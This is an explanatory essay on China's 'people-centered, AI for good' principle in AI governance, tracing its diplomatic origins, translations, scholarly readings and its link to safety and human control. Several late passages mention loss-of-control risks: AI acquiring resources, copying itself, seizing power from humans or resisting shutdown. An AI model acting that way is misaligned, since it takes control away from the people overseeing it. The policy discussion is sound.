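# China's "people-centered, AI for good" principle in AI governance

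## What is the principle, and where does it come from?

The Chinese government uses the phrase "people-centered, AI for good" (以人为本、智能向善) to introduce its position on AI governance, the laws, standards and international arrangements that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. The first half of the phrase, *yi ren wei ben*, literally means "taking people as the root". The second, *zhineng xiang shan*, means "intelligence directed toward the good". Each half has four characters, a common form for Chinese political phrases, and officials often combine them into one principle.

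Diplomats are the principle's main users. The best-known text that contains it is the Global AI Governance Initiative ("the Initiative"), which President Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023. Chinese ambassadors have also used the two phrases together at arms-control meetings in Geneva, and the defence ministry has applied them to weapons. English versions vary between texts, so the Chinese wording is a better guide to whether a document contains the principle or only something close to it.

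### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative in a keynote speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of the countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure and investment program. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published the same day, grouped it with three earlier Chinese proposals for world order: the Global Development Initiative, the Global Security Initiative and the Global Civilization Initiative. Five days after the speech, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, sent the document to the Secretary-General. His *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023) asked the UN to circulate it under five agenda items, which ranged from technology for sustainable development to the convention on biological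 weapons. The UN issued it on 30 October as document A/78/565.

Circulating the text did not mean that the General Assembly had adopted it. Zhang transmitted it "for your reference", and a letter of this kind conveys the views of the state that sends it, without a vote by the Assembly. The Initiative is not binding, has no signatories or deadlines, and creates no body to check what countries do. The official English text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), introduces its proposals with "we would like to suggest the following". The Chinese text uses the verb 倡议 ("to propose") here, which is also the noun translated as "Initiative" in the title.

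Eleven proposals follow. The original does not number them, but their order matters here:

1. A people-centered approach, with human well-being as the goal, and support for AI that helps with problems such as climate change.
2. Respect for the sovereignty and laws of countries that receive AI products from abroad, and opposition to using AI for disinformation or interference in other states.
3. AI for good: respect for international law, alignment with "humanity's common values", joint action against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and prudence in military applications.
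4. Equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, and opposition to exclusive blocs and to disruption of the AI supply chain.
5. Testing and assessment according to levels of risk, with AI always under human control.
6. Laws that protect privacy and data.
7. Fairness and non-discrimination.
8. Ethics first, with guidelines, ethical review and accountability.
9. Wide participation and decisions by consensus, with respect for differences in national policy.
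10. Technology for governing AI, including AI that helps to prevent AI risks.
11. A larger voice for developing countries, and support for UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI.

"People-centered" opens the document's first proposal and "AI for good" opens the third, with a proposal on national sovereignty between them. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' Chinese version, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, puts both phrases in quotation marks, as set terms. It calls the first a 理念 (an idea or concept) and the second a 宗旨 (a purpose), which the English version translates as "approach" and "principle". The English also seems stronger in the third proposal ("must adhere to") than in the first ("should uphold"), but the Chinese uses the same 应坚持, "should uphold", in both.

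The two halves of the principle nevertheless appeared together from the first day. In remarks on 18 October, the spokesperson listed the "core components" of the Initiative, beginning with a single sentence that combined a "people-centered approach" with "developing AI for the good of humanity". The list then covered equality between countries, risk testing, consensus-based rules and help for developing countries. It did not mention sovereignty by name, but it included "full respect for policies and practices among countries". The principle sounds more universal in this short form than in the full document, where a rule about states comes before the principle's second half.

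Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both "safety" and "security", so translators of all these texts have to choose between them. The first proposal's English phrase "ensuring social security" translates 社会安全, which means the safety or security of society, not pensions. Its preamble says AI should be more "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" in the English of the bilingual version that carries the name of the Cyberspace Administration's website, 中国网信网's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023). A later Chinese proposal, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), uses the same four Chinese nouns for these qualities, but its English version translates the first as "safety". "Secure" in the English version of a Chinese text on AI can therefore mean what an English-speaking researcher would call safety, and only the context can show which is meant.

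### Forerunners in arms control

China used both phrases almost two years before the Initiative, in a position paper on military AI. Li Song, the Chinese ambassador for disarmament, submitted the paper on 13 December 2021 to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and its members also use it as a forum for discussing autonomous weapons.

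The first half of the phrase is hard to recognize in the English version of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). Under the heading of law and ethics, countries are to "put people's well-being front and center", which reads like an ordinary remark about welfare, and to "follow the principle of AI for good". The phrase is clearer in Li's presentation of the paper in Chinese. According to a report by the state broadcaster's military desk, 央视军事's *中国就规范人工智能军事应用发声!* (2021), Li summarized this part of the paper with the words 坚持以人为本、智能向善原则, "uphold the principle of people-centered, AI for good". This wording has both halves in the order that later became standard, and a single word for "principle" applies to both. Li gave the principle a narrow purpose, which was that military AI should comply with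 international humanitarian law and its users should avoid indiscriminate killing and misuse. The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin said that the submission aimed at "advocating the concept of 'smart for good'", as quoted in CGTN's *China calls for 'responsible' use of AI in military* (2021). "Smart for good" is most likely another English translation of 智能向善.

The state news agency Xinhua (2022) reported that Li submitted a second paper in Geneva a year later, on 16 November 2022, to a meeting of the same convention. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) covers the ethics of AI in general, including civilian uses. Its English text has both parts of the principle in recognizable form: China describes itself as "advocating a people-centered approach and the principle of AI for good". The two parts had moved from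 a paragraph on weapons law to the opening statement of a position on AI as a whole, although the audience was still arms-control diplomats.

The Initiative took much of its content, not just a slogan, from these two papers. The 2021 paper already contained the appeal to "major countries" to be prudent with military AI, the opposition to "drawing ideological lines", and the vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security that fills the Initiative's preamble. The Initiative's eighth proposal, on ethics, closely follows the 2022 paper, including the phrase about the "responsibilities and power boundaries" of those who work with AI. The demand for human control also appears in both papers, applied to weapon systems in 2021 and to AI research and development generally in 2022. The Initiative added new material, such as the proposals on open-source technology, supply chains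 and a UN institution. It was also announced at a higher level, by the head of state at a summit, whereas an ambassador had presented the earlier papers to specialists in Geneva.

"People-centered" was used in Chinese domestic AI policy before it appeared in these papers. In September 2021, a national expert committee on AI governance issued ethical norms for everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. The first of the six basic requirements is to increase human well-being, and its explanation begins with 坚持以人为本, "uphold the people-centered approach", as reprinted in 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2024).

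### Later uses, from 2023 to 2026

Six weeks after Xi's announcement, defence ministry spokesperson Wu Qian again applied the same two principles to military AI. When a reporter asked about a possible agreement with the United States to limit AI in weapons, Wu replied that China was ready to work with all parties according to the principles of “以人为本” (people-centered) and “智能向善” (AI for good), and to ensure that such weapon systems always remain under human control (国防部网, *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用*, 2023).

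The wording is looser in the resolution that Chinese officials present as their main success at the United Nations. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Bloomberg (2024) described it as non-binding and "largely symbolic", and noted that the United States was among the co-sponsors. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) does not contain the Chinese pair of phrases in English, but one long paragraph of the preamble has similar expressions. It says that AI systems should be "human-centric", in line with "the principle of artificial intelligence for good for all", and describes the information society as "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented". The last expression is UN language from the 2003 World Summit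 on the Information Society, so its presence is weak evidence of Chinese influence. "Artificial intelligence for good for all" is closer to the second half of the principle, but the same paragraph also requires full respect for human rights and expressly excludes military AI.

Three days later, a vocabulary column in the state newspaper China Daily, *加强人工智能能力建设国际合作决议 a resolution on enhancing international cooperation for AI capacity building* (2024), told Chinese readers that the resolution stresses the principle of 以人为本、智能向善、造福人类, "people-centered, AI for good, benefiting humanity". This wording turns loosely related UN phrases into China's own, tidier formula. Evidence that the world has endorsed the principle would have to come from the resolution itself, and its English text gives only partial support.

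A closer match followed within days, when the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued a declaration on AI governance. The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English version, states that all countries should "uphold a people-centred approach and adhere to the principle of AI for good". The sentence containing both phrases goes on to equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries. The phrases here introduce a claim about fairness between states, which the Initiative places in its fourth and eleventh proposals.

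By that autumn a competing phrase was in use. Speaking about AI and chemistry in October, the Chinese delegation told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons that China develops AI that is 向善为民, "directed toward the good and for the people" (*中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言*, 2024). The phrase combines the two older ones, keeping 向善 from "AI for good" and replacing "taking people as the root" with the simpler "for the people".

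The compressed phrase reached a much larger audience on 26 July 2025, when the World AI Conference published the Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan covers similar ground to the Initiative in thirteen points, with more on infrastructure, data and energy. Its Chinese text, in 环球网's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), opens its list of principles with 向善为民 and contains neither 以人为本 nor 智能向善. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs translated 向善为民 as "AI for good and in service of humanity", which is only similar in wording to "people-centered, AI for good". Next on the list is respect for national sovereignty, which also came directly after "people-centered" in the Initiative. Four days later, China sent the plan to the UN Secretary-General, much as it had done with the Initiative. The UN circulated the letter as *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025).

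Chinese diplomats went on using the original pair of principles after the Action Plan gave them a second formula. In November 2025 China (2025) submitted a working paper to the parties of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that recalled the two earlier position papers and named the principles of “以人为本” and “智能向善”, in quotation marks as in the Initiative. In the same month China (2025) answered a UN commission's request for views on science and technology in the age of AI by submitting the text of the Initiative again. China's submission to the UN on military AI from the same year, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, also has a separate heading for each principle.

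Officials were still using the two phrases together a month before the change of 2026. On 17 June, Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said at a press event for the upcoming World AI Conference that China would "uphold the principle of being people-centered and of developing AI for good", in the English wording of Xinhua's *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July* (2026). On 3 July, Vice President Han Zheng told a forum in Beijing that the Initiative advocates "a people-centered approach and the development of AI for the good of humanity", according to Xinhua's *China to promote forging of widely-accepted global AI governance system* (2026). The English version of Han's statement is worded almost the same as the foreign ministry's summary of October 2023.

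### The change of wording in July 2026

Two weeks after Han's remarks, Xi opened the conference in Shanghai and used a different second half of the phrase. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, Xi (2026) said all countries should hold to the idea of 以人为本、向上向善, officially translated as "take a people-centered approach and develop AI for the positive and for good". This version keeps "people-centered" but replaces 智能 ("intelligence") with 向上 (literally "upward") before 向善 ("toward the good").

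The wording was deliberate. 向上向善 occurs three times in the speech: in the welcome, in the sentence that introduces Xi's four proposals, and in the closing passage, where Xi also called for measures against loss of control. 智能向善 does not occur at all. Xi gave no reason for the new phrase and did not present it as a correction. The speech refers to the Initiative by name and lists it first among China's contributions to AI governance, ahead of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the new body in Shanghai whose creation Xi was celebrating. The translators still rendered 安全 (*anquan*) in different ways. They translated 安全可控 as "secure and controllable" in one passage, and the single word 安全 as "safety and security" in another.

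It is unclear whether the new wording has replaced the old one or is used alongside it. The old English phrase appeared again the next day in the title of *AI for good, co-creating the future* (Chen, 2026), an article by Chen Zhimin, a vice president of Fudan University in Shanghai. In September, Xiao and Fu (2026) repeated Xi's "for the positive and for good" in *A Vision for AI Development*, a commentary in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, and wrote that it had "pointed the way for global AI governance". Neither article is a government statement. The English phrase is also poor evidence because both Chinese versions contain 向善, and a translator could reasonably write "AI for good" for either.

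In 2025, a Chinese working paper used the original pair again four months after the Action Plan, which gives some reason to expect that the two will coexist. But the Action Plan was a conference document, while the new phrase comes from Xi himself, so the officials who draft China's next statements have a stronger reason to copy it.

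## What do "people-centered" and "AI for good" mean?

The Initiative does not define either phrase. Each introduces a proposal, so readers have to infer the phrase's meaning from the sentences that follow. In a 2025 paper on military AI, Chinese diplomats defined the phrases more explicitly and divided the ideas between them differently.

### "People-centered" in the Initiative

The people-centered proposal begins with the goal of increasing the common well-being of humanity. Its two preconditions are ensuring 社会安全 ("social security" in the official English) and respecting 人类权益 ("the rights and interests of humanity"). It also calls for AI to always develop in a way that benefits human civilization.

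The word "premise" (前提) makes the two conditions stricter than the goal. Read literally, it means that a government or company cannot justify an AI system by its benefits if the system endangers society or violates rights. But the Initiative has no rule for cases in which the two conditions conflict. For example, a city might install facial recognition cameras on every street to prevent attacks, which could make it safer but intrude on residents' privacy. Both the police and their critics could appeal to the people-centered approach. The expert committee's 2021 ethical norms come closer to an order of priority, because their explanation of the people-centered approach includes 公共利益优先, "priority for the public interest", which has no equivalent in the Initiative.

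English readers can easily misunderstand both conditions. The term 社会安全 is broad enough to cover public order as well as physical safety, and nothing in the proposal narrows it. It does not mean welfare, which is 社会保障.

The translation of 人类权益 is accurate, but the usual Chinese term for human rights is 人权. 权益 combines "rights" with "interests", and 人类 means humankind as a whole. The difference matters because an individual can normally claim a right against a government, whereas a government can weigh one group's interests against another's. 人权 does not occur in the Chinese text of the Initiative, but Chinese officials do use the word when they discuss the principle. It appears next to "people-centered" in the 2021 ethical norms and the 2025 paper on military AI.

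Even when Chinese scholars use the term 人权 (human rights), they do not always mean what a Western lawyer would. Qin Qianhong and Luo Shilong (2025) defend a "developmental" view of human rights in *人工智能时代人权治理观念的三重革新*, an article on AI and human rights that does not deal with the principle itself. They consider this view more dynamic and comprehensive than the "liberal" view, which they call static and one-sided.

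### "AI for good" in the Initiative

Outside China, "AI for Good" is best known as the name of a UN summit in Geneva about uses of AI in areas such as health, climate and clean energy. Chinese writers use 智能向善 for this too. In *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft paper from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, Gu Dengchen, Liu Ming, Sheng Shuyang and colleagues (2024) use the phrase for the summit's collection of model projects. Their examples include an Alibaba language model for Southeast Asian languages and a digital bank clerk for elderly customers.

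In the Initiative, projects like these would fit better under "people-centered", which also covers sustainable development. The proposal on AI for good is mostly about restraint. Its first demand concerns international law. The official English, "respect the relevant international laws", is weaker than the Chinese, 遵守适用的国际法, which means "comply with applicable international law". Applicable law is the law that binds a state in a given situation, although governments often dispute which law that is.

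The next demand is that AI conform to humanity's common values, officially listed as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. In *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* (2024), Zhang Dongdong, a lecturer in Marxism at Dalian Maritime University, argues that Western governments present their own values as universal when they write rules for AI, which prevents a worldwide consensus. Zhang sees the common values as a basis that countries with different cultures and political systems could share. This is possible partly because the list is so abstract that even governments with completely different views of democracy can accept the word. But that abstraction also means the list would rarely settle whether a particular AI system is acceptable.

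The call for joint action against misuse names terrorists, extremist forces and international criminal groups. Governments appear only in the sentence on military AI. The proposal therefore calls for enforcement against criminals but only urges states to be careful.

Some Chinese writers use "AI for good" more broadly. In *智能向善的新解法*, an article for the newspaper Legal Daily, Yang Xingfang (2025) defines it as developing and using AI for human well-being, social fairness and justice, and a sustainable environment. The Initiative puts well-being and sustainability in its people-centered proposal, so Yang's definition of "AI for good" includes much of what the Initiative means by "people-centered".

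### The definitions of 2025

The clearest official definitions are in China's submission to the UN on military AI, the English version of which is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). The second of its five principles is "people-centered" and the third is "AI for good."

In this military context, "people-centered" has four elements: humans always bear final responsibility; relevant weapon systems must be under human control; military uses of AI should respect and protect human dignity and human rights; and those uses should follow humanity's common values. "AI for good" has three: military AI should help to maintain peace; it should comply with international humanitarian law (the law that protects civilians and limits methods of warfare) and other applicable law; and its users should "strive to reduce collateral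 casualties", meaning unintended deaths and injuries.

Two elements of the Initiative have moved to "people-centered". Human control was in the fifth proposal, on risk testing, and humanity's common values were in "AI for good". Roughly, "people-centered" now covers the people involved (who controls a weapon, who answers for it and whose dignity it must not violate), and "AI for good" covers the purposes and effects of using it. This division is easier to apply than the Initiative's, but the change also shows that Chinese officials do not treat the boundary between the halves as fixed.

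The demand for human control leaves room for exceptions because it applies to "relevant" weapon systems (相关武器系统) without listing them. China's original text calls for 由人控制, "control by people", which could mean that a person approves every shot or only that a person supervises the system. The 2021 ethical norms, which cover civilian AI, are more concrete and give people the right to stop an AI system at any time.

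Two hypothetical cases can test whether the two halves of the principle have different requirements. In the first, an army uses AI to find targets in a war of aggression against a neighbouring country, and an officer checks every target and takes responsibility for every strike. This meets the requirements for human control and responsibility, but the weapon is not "AI for good", because it does not help to maintain peace and the war is illegal. It does not fully meet the "people-centered" requirement either, since that half now includes humanity's common values, and peace is the first of them. Elsewhere in the submission, China's diplomats also ask countries to ensure that AI does not become a tool for invasion.

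In the second case, an automatic system defends a town against rockets. The rockets arrive within seconds, so the system fires without human approval. It saves many lives and endangers few, which is close to what "AI for good" demands. Whether it is also "people-centered" depends on what counts as human control. The system fails if a person must approve each shot, but it may pass if a commander only has to switch it on, limit the area it covers and be able to shut it down. The submission does not specify which standard applies. It also has no clause allowing the lives saved to make up for missing human control, so a strict reader would have to reject a defensive weapon that humans cannot control, however useful it is.

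### Similar phrases: "the people" and "human-centred AI"

"People-centered" is also the usual English translation of 以人民为中心 (literally "taking the people as the center"), a slogan of the Communist Party under Xi. The AI principle uses 人, which means a person or human beings in general, while the slogan uses 人民, which means "the people", the political community in whose name the Party governs.

Lu Weihong and Zhang Tianjing's *The Value Orientation of Artificial Intelligence Development* (2026) shows how close in meaning the two phrases can be. Lu and Zhang base Chinese AI policy on 以人民为中心, which appears as "people-centered" in the English keywords, and trace it back through the Party's leaders to Marx. When they turn to international policy, they cite the Initiative's 以人为本 without remarking on the change of term. They also quote a 2012 speech in which Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, explained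 this phrase about human beings by referring to the people. He called for 以人为本 to guide all work in science and technology, so that "the broad masses of the people" could share the results.

The two phrases differ more reliably in who is supposed to benefit. In Lu and Zhang's account of domestic policy, AI has to serve the Chinese population through better public services and "common prosperity", the Party's term for a fairer distribution of wealth. In the Initiative, the beneficiary is humanity. Even this difference does not strictly separate domestic from foreign policy, because Zhang Dongdong lists 人民中心, a short form of the Party's phrase, among the core ideas of China's Global Development Initiative.

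The other related term is "human-centred AI". The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019, and the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles based on them that year. Under the heading of human-centred values, the 2019 OECD principles require those who develop and operate AI to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights. "Human-centred" here mainly concerns individual rights, while "people-centered" in the Initiative mainly concerns collective well-being, with rights and interests as a condition for pursuing it. The full documents differ less, because the Initiative covers privacy and discrimination in separate proposals.

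In *Building “AI for Good” Community with Shared Future*, Tsinghua researchers Zhu and Chen (2022) emphasize what the two approaches have in common. They mention China's "people-centered" principle in the same sentence as China's role in shaping the G20 principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and they present both as a single contribution to global governance without comparing the definitions.

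Chinese translations make the difference harder to see, because 以人为本 can also translate the Western term "human-centered". Wu Peiying and Liu Qian (2025), in *以人为本的价值重构*, give "human-centered" as the English for 人本, the short form of the phrase. Zhang Dongdong and the Alibaba and Tsinghua paper both cite *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2023 report by a UN advisory body, as 以人为本的人工智能治理, "people-centered AI governance". The English title doesn't contain that phrase, and Gu and colleagues elsewhere translate it more literally as 为人类治理人工智能, "governing AI for humankind". A Chinese reader who saw only the first translation could conclude that the UN had adopted China's wording. However, these are scholars' translations, and official Chinese versions of the OECD and G20 principles would be better evidence of how the government understands "human-centred".

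### What Chinese scholars make of the principle

Part of the Chinese literature responds to an official request. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a policy on applying AI throughout the economy. Lu and Zhang report that the council used the policy to ask philosophers and social scientists to work towards a theoretical system of "AI for good". An article that praises the principle is therefore weak evidence that scholars find it useful, and works that add conditions or identify problems are more informative.

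Zhang Dongdong and the Alibaba and Tsinghua paper repeat the official pairing of an idea and a purpose without defining either. On the domestic side, Lu and Zhang argue that AI must not become a tool for capital to pursue profit or serve only certain regions and groups, and they acknowledge that it can destroy jobs and widen income gaps. But their chapter on "AI for good" is about relations between states. It covers joint development, shared security and shared results, and criticizes countries that cut off chip supplies. They hardly discuss what would make an AI system itself good.

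In *The Civilizational Narrative of the Governance Logic*, Tu and Zhu (2026) discuss how the two halves of the principle relate. They treat "people-centered" as the driving force and "AI for good" as the result. Because AI can both enable people and replace them, they argue, examining the technology alone can't establish whether it is good. The judgment has to start from the needs of "real and historical" people, a Marxist expression for people in their actual social conditions. This gives a philosophical reason for putting "people-centered" first. Tu and Zhu describe their account as a reflection on civilization more than a practical method, and it would not decide either of the two weapons cases above.

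*放心与放大* (2026), by the Fudan University philosophers Yang Qingfeng and Li Kaiyang, comes much closer to a usable test. It divides "AI for good" into reassuring people (放心) and enlarging their abilities (放大). Yang and Li borrowed this pair from the research institute of the technology company Tencent, a partner in the project, though they state that their views are their own.

Reassurance requires that people affected by a system can understand the basis of its important decisions, object or demand human review, and find out who is responsible when something goes wrong. If an algorithm refuses someone a loan, for example, that person should get an explanation and be able to have a human check the decision. The authors insist that efficiency must not override the right to intervene, especially in medical diagnosis and criminal sentencing.

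Their conditions for enlarging abilities are less common in policy documents. The main one is that people can still do a task on their own, or have learned to do it better, once the AI is gone. A tool that makes someone faster but unable to work without it does not meet this condition. They also criticize chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs to please them, because this satisfies a preference but harms the user's real interest. The two parts of the theory, reassurance and enlargement, limit each other. Without reassurance, AI could make society efficient but leave people no effective way to appeal. Governance that offered only reassurance could be safe but leave people no more capable than before.

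Wu and Liu focus more on what prevents companies and regulators from following the principle. In their paper on generative AI in the media, they identify two obstacles, which are the conflict between online platforms' commercial logic and human-centered values, and rules that leave responsibility unclear. They also warn against reducing "people" to "users", since a product can be convenient for its users and still harm others. Yang Qingfeng and Li Kaiyang agree that good intentions are not enough. They write that ethical appeals do not automatically lead to a fair distribution of benefits when a few companies control computing power and data. Lu and Zhang also object to monopolies, but they write about world politics and mainly mean monopolies held by Western countries.

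Jiang Xiaojuan, an economist and former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, has asked most directly what "good" means. According to an English summary of a speech in Chongqing, Jiang (2026), in *AI for Good*, observed that international agreement on principles such as safety, fairness and transparency is strong, but that these principles remain vague about implementation. Jiang proposed judging AI by its rationality (including efficient use of resources and gains in welfare), its utility and the degree of social consensus behind it, with measurable criteria and a responsible party for each. This goes further than the Initiative, where "good" depends on law and a list of values. It also makes disagreement easier to see, because an AI system can be efficient and useful while much of the public opposes it.

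## How does the principle frame AI safety?

The word *anquan* (safety or security) appears in the Initiative's preamble, which asks all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security", but not in the principle itself. Under the Initiative's proposals, benefits do not justify an AI system that endangers society, but a government is also wrong to make AI safer by keeping it from other countries, because that neglects development.

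### Dangers, remedies and access

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English text covers dangers from several kinds of actor. Terrorists and criminal groups may misuse AI. States may use it to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". Developers may train systems on inaccurate data, or build systems whose behaviour they cannot explain or predict.

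AI safety researchers work on misuse and unpredictable behaviour too, but protecting a social system from foreign influence is a political aim. A foreign chatbot might accurately answer questions about a party that the local government has banned. The chatbot would be working as its developers intended, but the government could call its answers interference.

Most of the Initiative's remedies are in its fifth proposal. Under it, governments should promote testing based on levels of risk, followed by "tiered and category-based management", which means stricter rules for riskier systems and different rules for different kinds. For example, a program that diagnoses cancer would need more testing than one that recommends music. Developers should also build AI that others can review, monitor and trace, so that after a wrong diagnosis an investigator could find out which data and which version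 of the program produced it. The Initiative does not define the levels of risk, whereas the European Union's AI Act defines four, from minimal to unacceptable.

The same proposal demands that "R&D entities", the organizations that develop AI, ensure human control, but it makes no such demand of the police forces or ministries that use the finished systems.

The framework also covers unequal access, because development is half of the pair. The Initiative opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. It names no country, but American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the obvious example. Governments that block such sales usually cite security, often the fear that the buyer's military will use the chips. The Initiative calls for prudence in military AI, so it does not dismiss this fear, but it offers no way to decide when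 a restriction is justified. The word "unilateral" suggests that China would object less to limits that countries agreed on together.

### What changed in July 2026

Nine days before his speech in Shanghai, Xi told a meeting of Chinese scientists that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly apparent. He asked them to promote technology that is 向上向善、安全可控、造福人民 ("for the positive and for good, secure and controllable, benefiting the people"). The first four characters replaced "AI for good" in Shanghai, where Xi spoke of benefiting 人类 (humanity) rather than 人民, the Party's word for the people.

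In the Shanghai speech, Xi still paired development with security but said more about risk than the Initiative had. The first of his four proposals was about openness and innovation, and the second was about risk. He called AI a "trusted tool for humanity" and asked countries to take its "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) seriously, but he did not define these terms. 内生 means "arising from within" and probably refers to faults in AI systems themselves, such as a model that behaves unpredictably. 衍生 means "derived" and would cover the consequences of using AI, such as job losses.

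The remedies changed as well. Xi listed laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but did not repeat the Initiative's call for testing by risk level. Early warning and emergency response are for dangers that appear after a system is released or that pre-release testing missed.

Near the end, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. The Chinese sentence is more demanding than the English. In the Chinese, the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve these measures, while in the English they are only asked to "constantly refine" them.

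In another passage, China sounds more cautious in the English translation than in the Chinese original. Xi said that China has always upheld 发展和安全并重, the equal weighting of development and security. The official translation, that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", omits the equal weighting. Xi then compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

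Xi follows the demand that AI stay under human control with a warning to other governments, saying countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Like the Initiative, the warning gives no test for telling an excessive security claim from a reasonable one. China may need such a test itself. Arcesati mentioned media reports that it might restrict access to Chinese open-source models, and foreign users could then cite Xi's warning against the restrictions.

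State media did not all repeat the new language on risk. 求是网's *推动人工智能以人为本、向上向善* (2026), a commentary published the next day on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, follows Xi's passage on risk closely. However, it replaces "always under human control" with the older "secure and controllable" and leaves out loss of control. A day later, the state broadcaster kept both the phrase and the mention of loss of control in 央视新闻's *从这些妙喻读懂人工智能时代之问的中国答案* (2026), so the omission is weak evidence of disagreement. The website's editors may only have thought that "secure and controllable" meant the same thing.

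The broadcaster's commentary also lists the rules China is said to use to balance development and security. They include regulations on recommendation algorithms and generative AI, a safety-testing standard for AI agents, and rules on the "ecosystem" of online information, which govern what people may publish. The list thus presents controlling content and preventing technical failure as parts of the same achievement.

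### Control by whom, and over what?

On 16 July, the day before the speech, *Qiushi* published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"), an essay about human control by Wen Ping (2026), a pen name used for commentaries. Wen Ping asks whether people will give up their judgment and submit to what algorithms produce, and whether human work will shrink to labelling data. The essay is about these risks, not machines that escape from a laboratory. Wen Ping sees a deeper danger in AI deciding who receives information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor challenge the decisions, a loss of control that could happen even if every system worked as designed.

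Wen Ping traces the mistake to a Western habit of measuring everything by efficiency and answers it with Marx's view that machines extend human abilities and should not rule over people. Wen proposes ethics review from research through to use, systems whose decisions people can trace and explain, clear liability for companies, and public education about algorithms, and warns that without such constraints "technology for good" remains a slogan. The essay still uses the older phrase 以人为本、智能向善 for the "web of institutions" it calls for. But the duties it proposes fall on companies, platforms and developers. It sets no limits on the state's own use of algorithms, although a government office can also allocate resources in ways that nobody outside can question.

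Both Xi and Wen Ping call AI a tool. Yang Qingfeng, the Fudan philosopher who helped to develop the theory of reassurance and enlargement, thinks this view is short-sighted. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report for a forum at the same Shanghai conference, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that it makes people overlook the risks of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. They write that the usual method of identifying, measuring and then managing a risk works for ordinary AI but fails when nobody can estimate the probability of harm and when the system changes the people who are supposed to supervise it.

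If they are right, the Initiative's risk levels will be least useful for the most powerful systems. Their own proposal is a kind of contract between humans and AI that would suspend an action when an ethical conflict arises and leave the decision to people. The contract still assumes that the system will stop when told to, and researchers who worry about loss of control are not sure it will.

Chinese experts have no agreed definition of loss of control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, notes that Chinese authors generally understand the term as the opposite of control. On this understanding, any case that falls short of the required level of control counts as loss of control. Xi's phrase could then cover both an AI that resists being shut down and a company that cannot explain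 its own algorithm.

Xi has since raised the demand for human control with the United States. At the White House on 24 September 2026, he told President Donald Trump that the two countries should continue their dialogue on AI and prevent its misuse together, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). He then called, in a single sentence, for keeping human control over AI and upholding 以人为本、向上向善. That sentence links the principle to human control more directly than the Initiative does, and it shows that Xi kept using the new wording after July.

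When Xi met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that China and the United States should strengthen communication, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI is "always under human control". Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) reports this as Xi's own position. Its paragraph on what both sides agreed mentions an action plan for the relationship, but not AI.

The American account is narrower than China's and requires less. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His version covers only military decisions, and a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. China's version covers all AI but does not commit the United States to anything.

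### The principle in Chinese guidance

Inside China, the AI Safety Governance Framework connects the principle to technical safety. A national cybersecurity standards committee issued it in September 2024 to carry out the Initiative, and it cites both halves of the principle at the start. It matches risks with technical and organizational measures. One risk is that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take power from humans. Chinese technical guidance therefore described loss of control almost two years before Xi spoke of it in Shanghai. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. But the framework is only guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it.

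### A worked case: the ethics review measures of 2026

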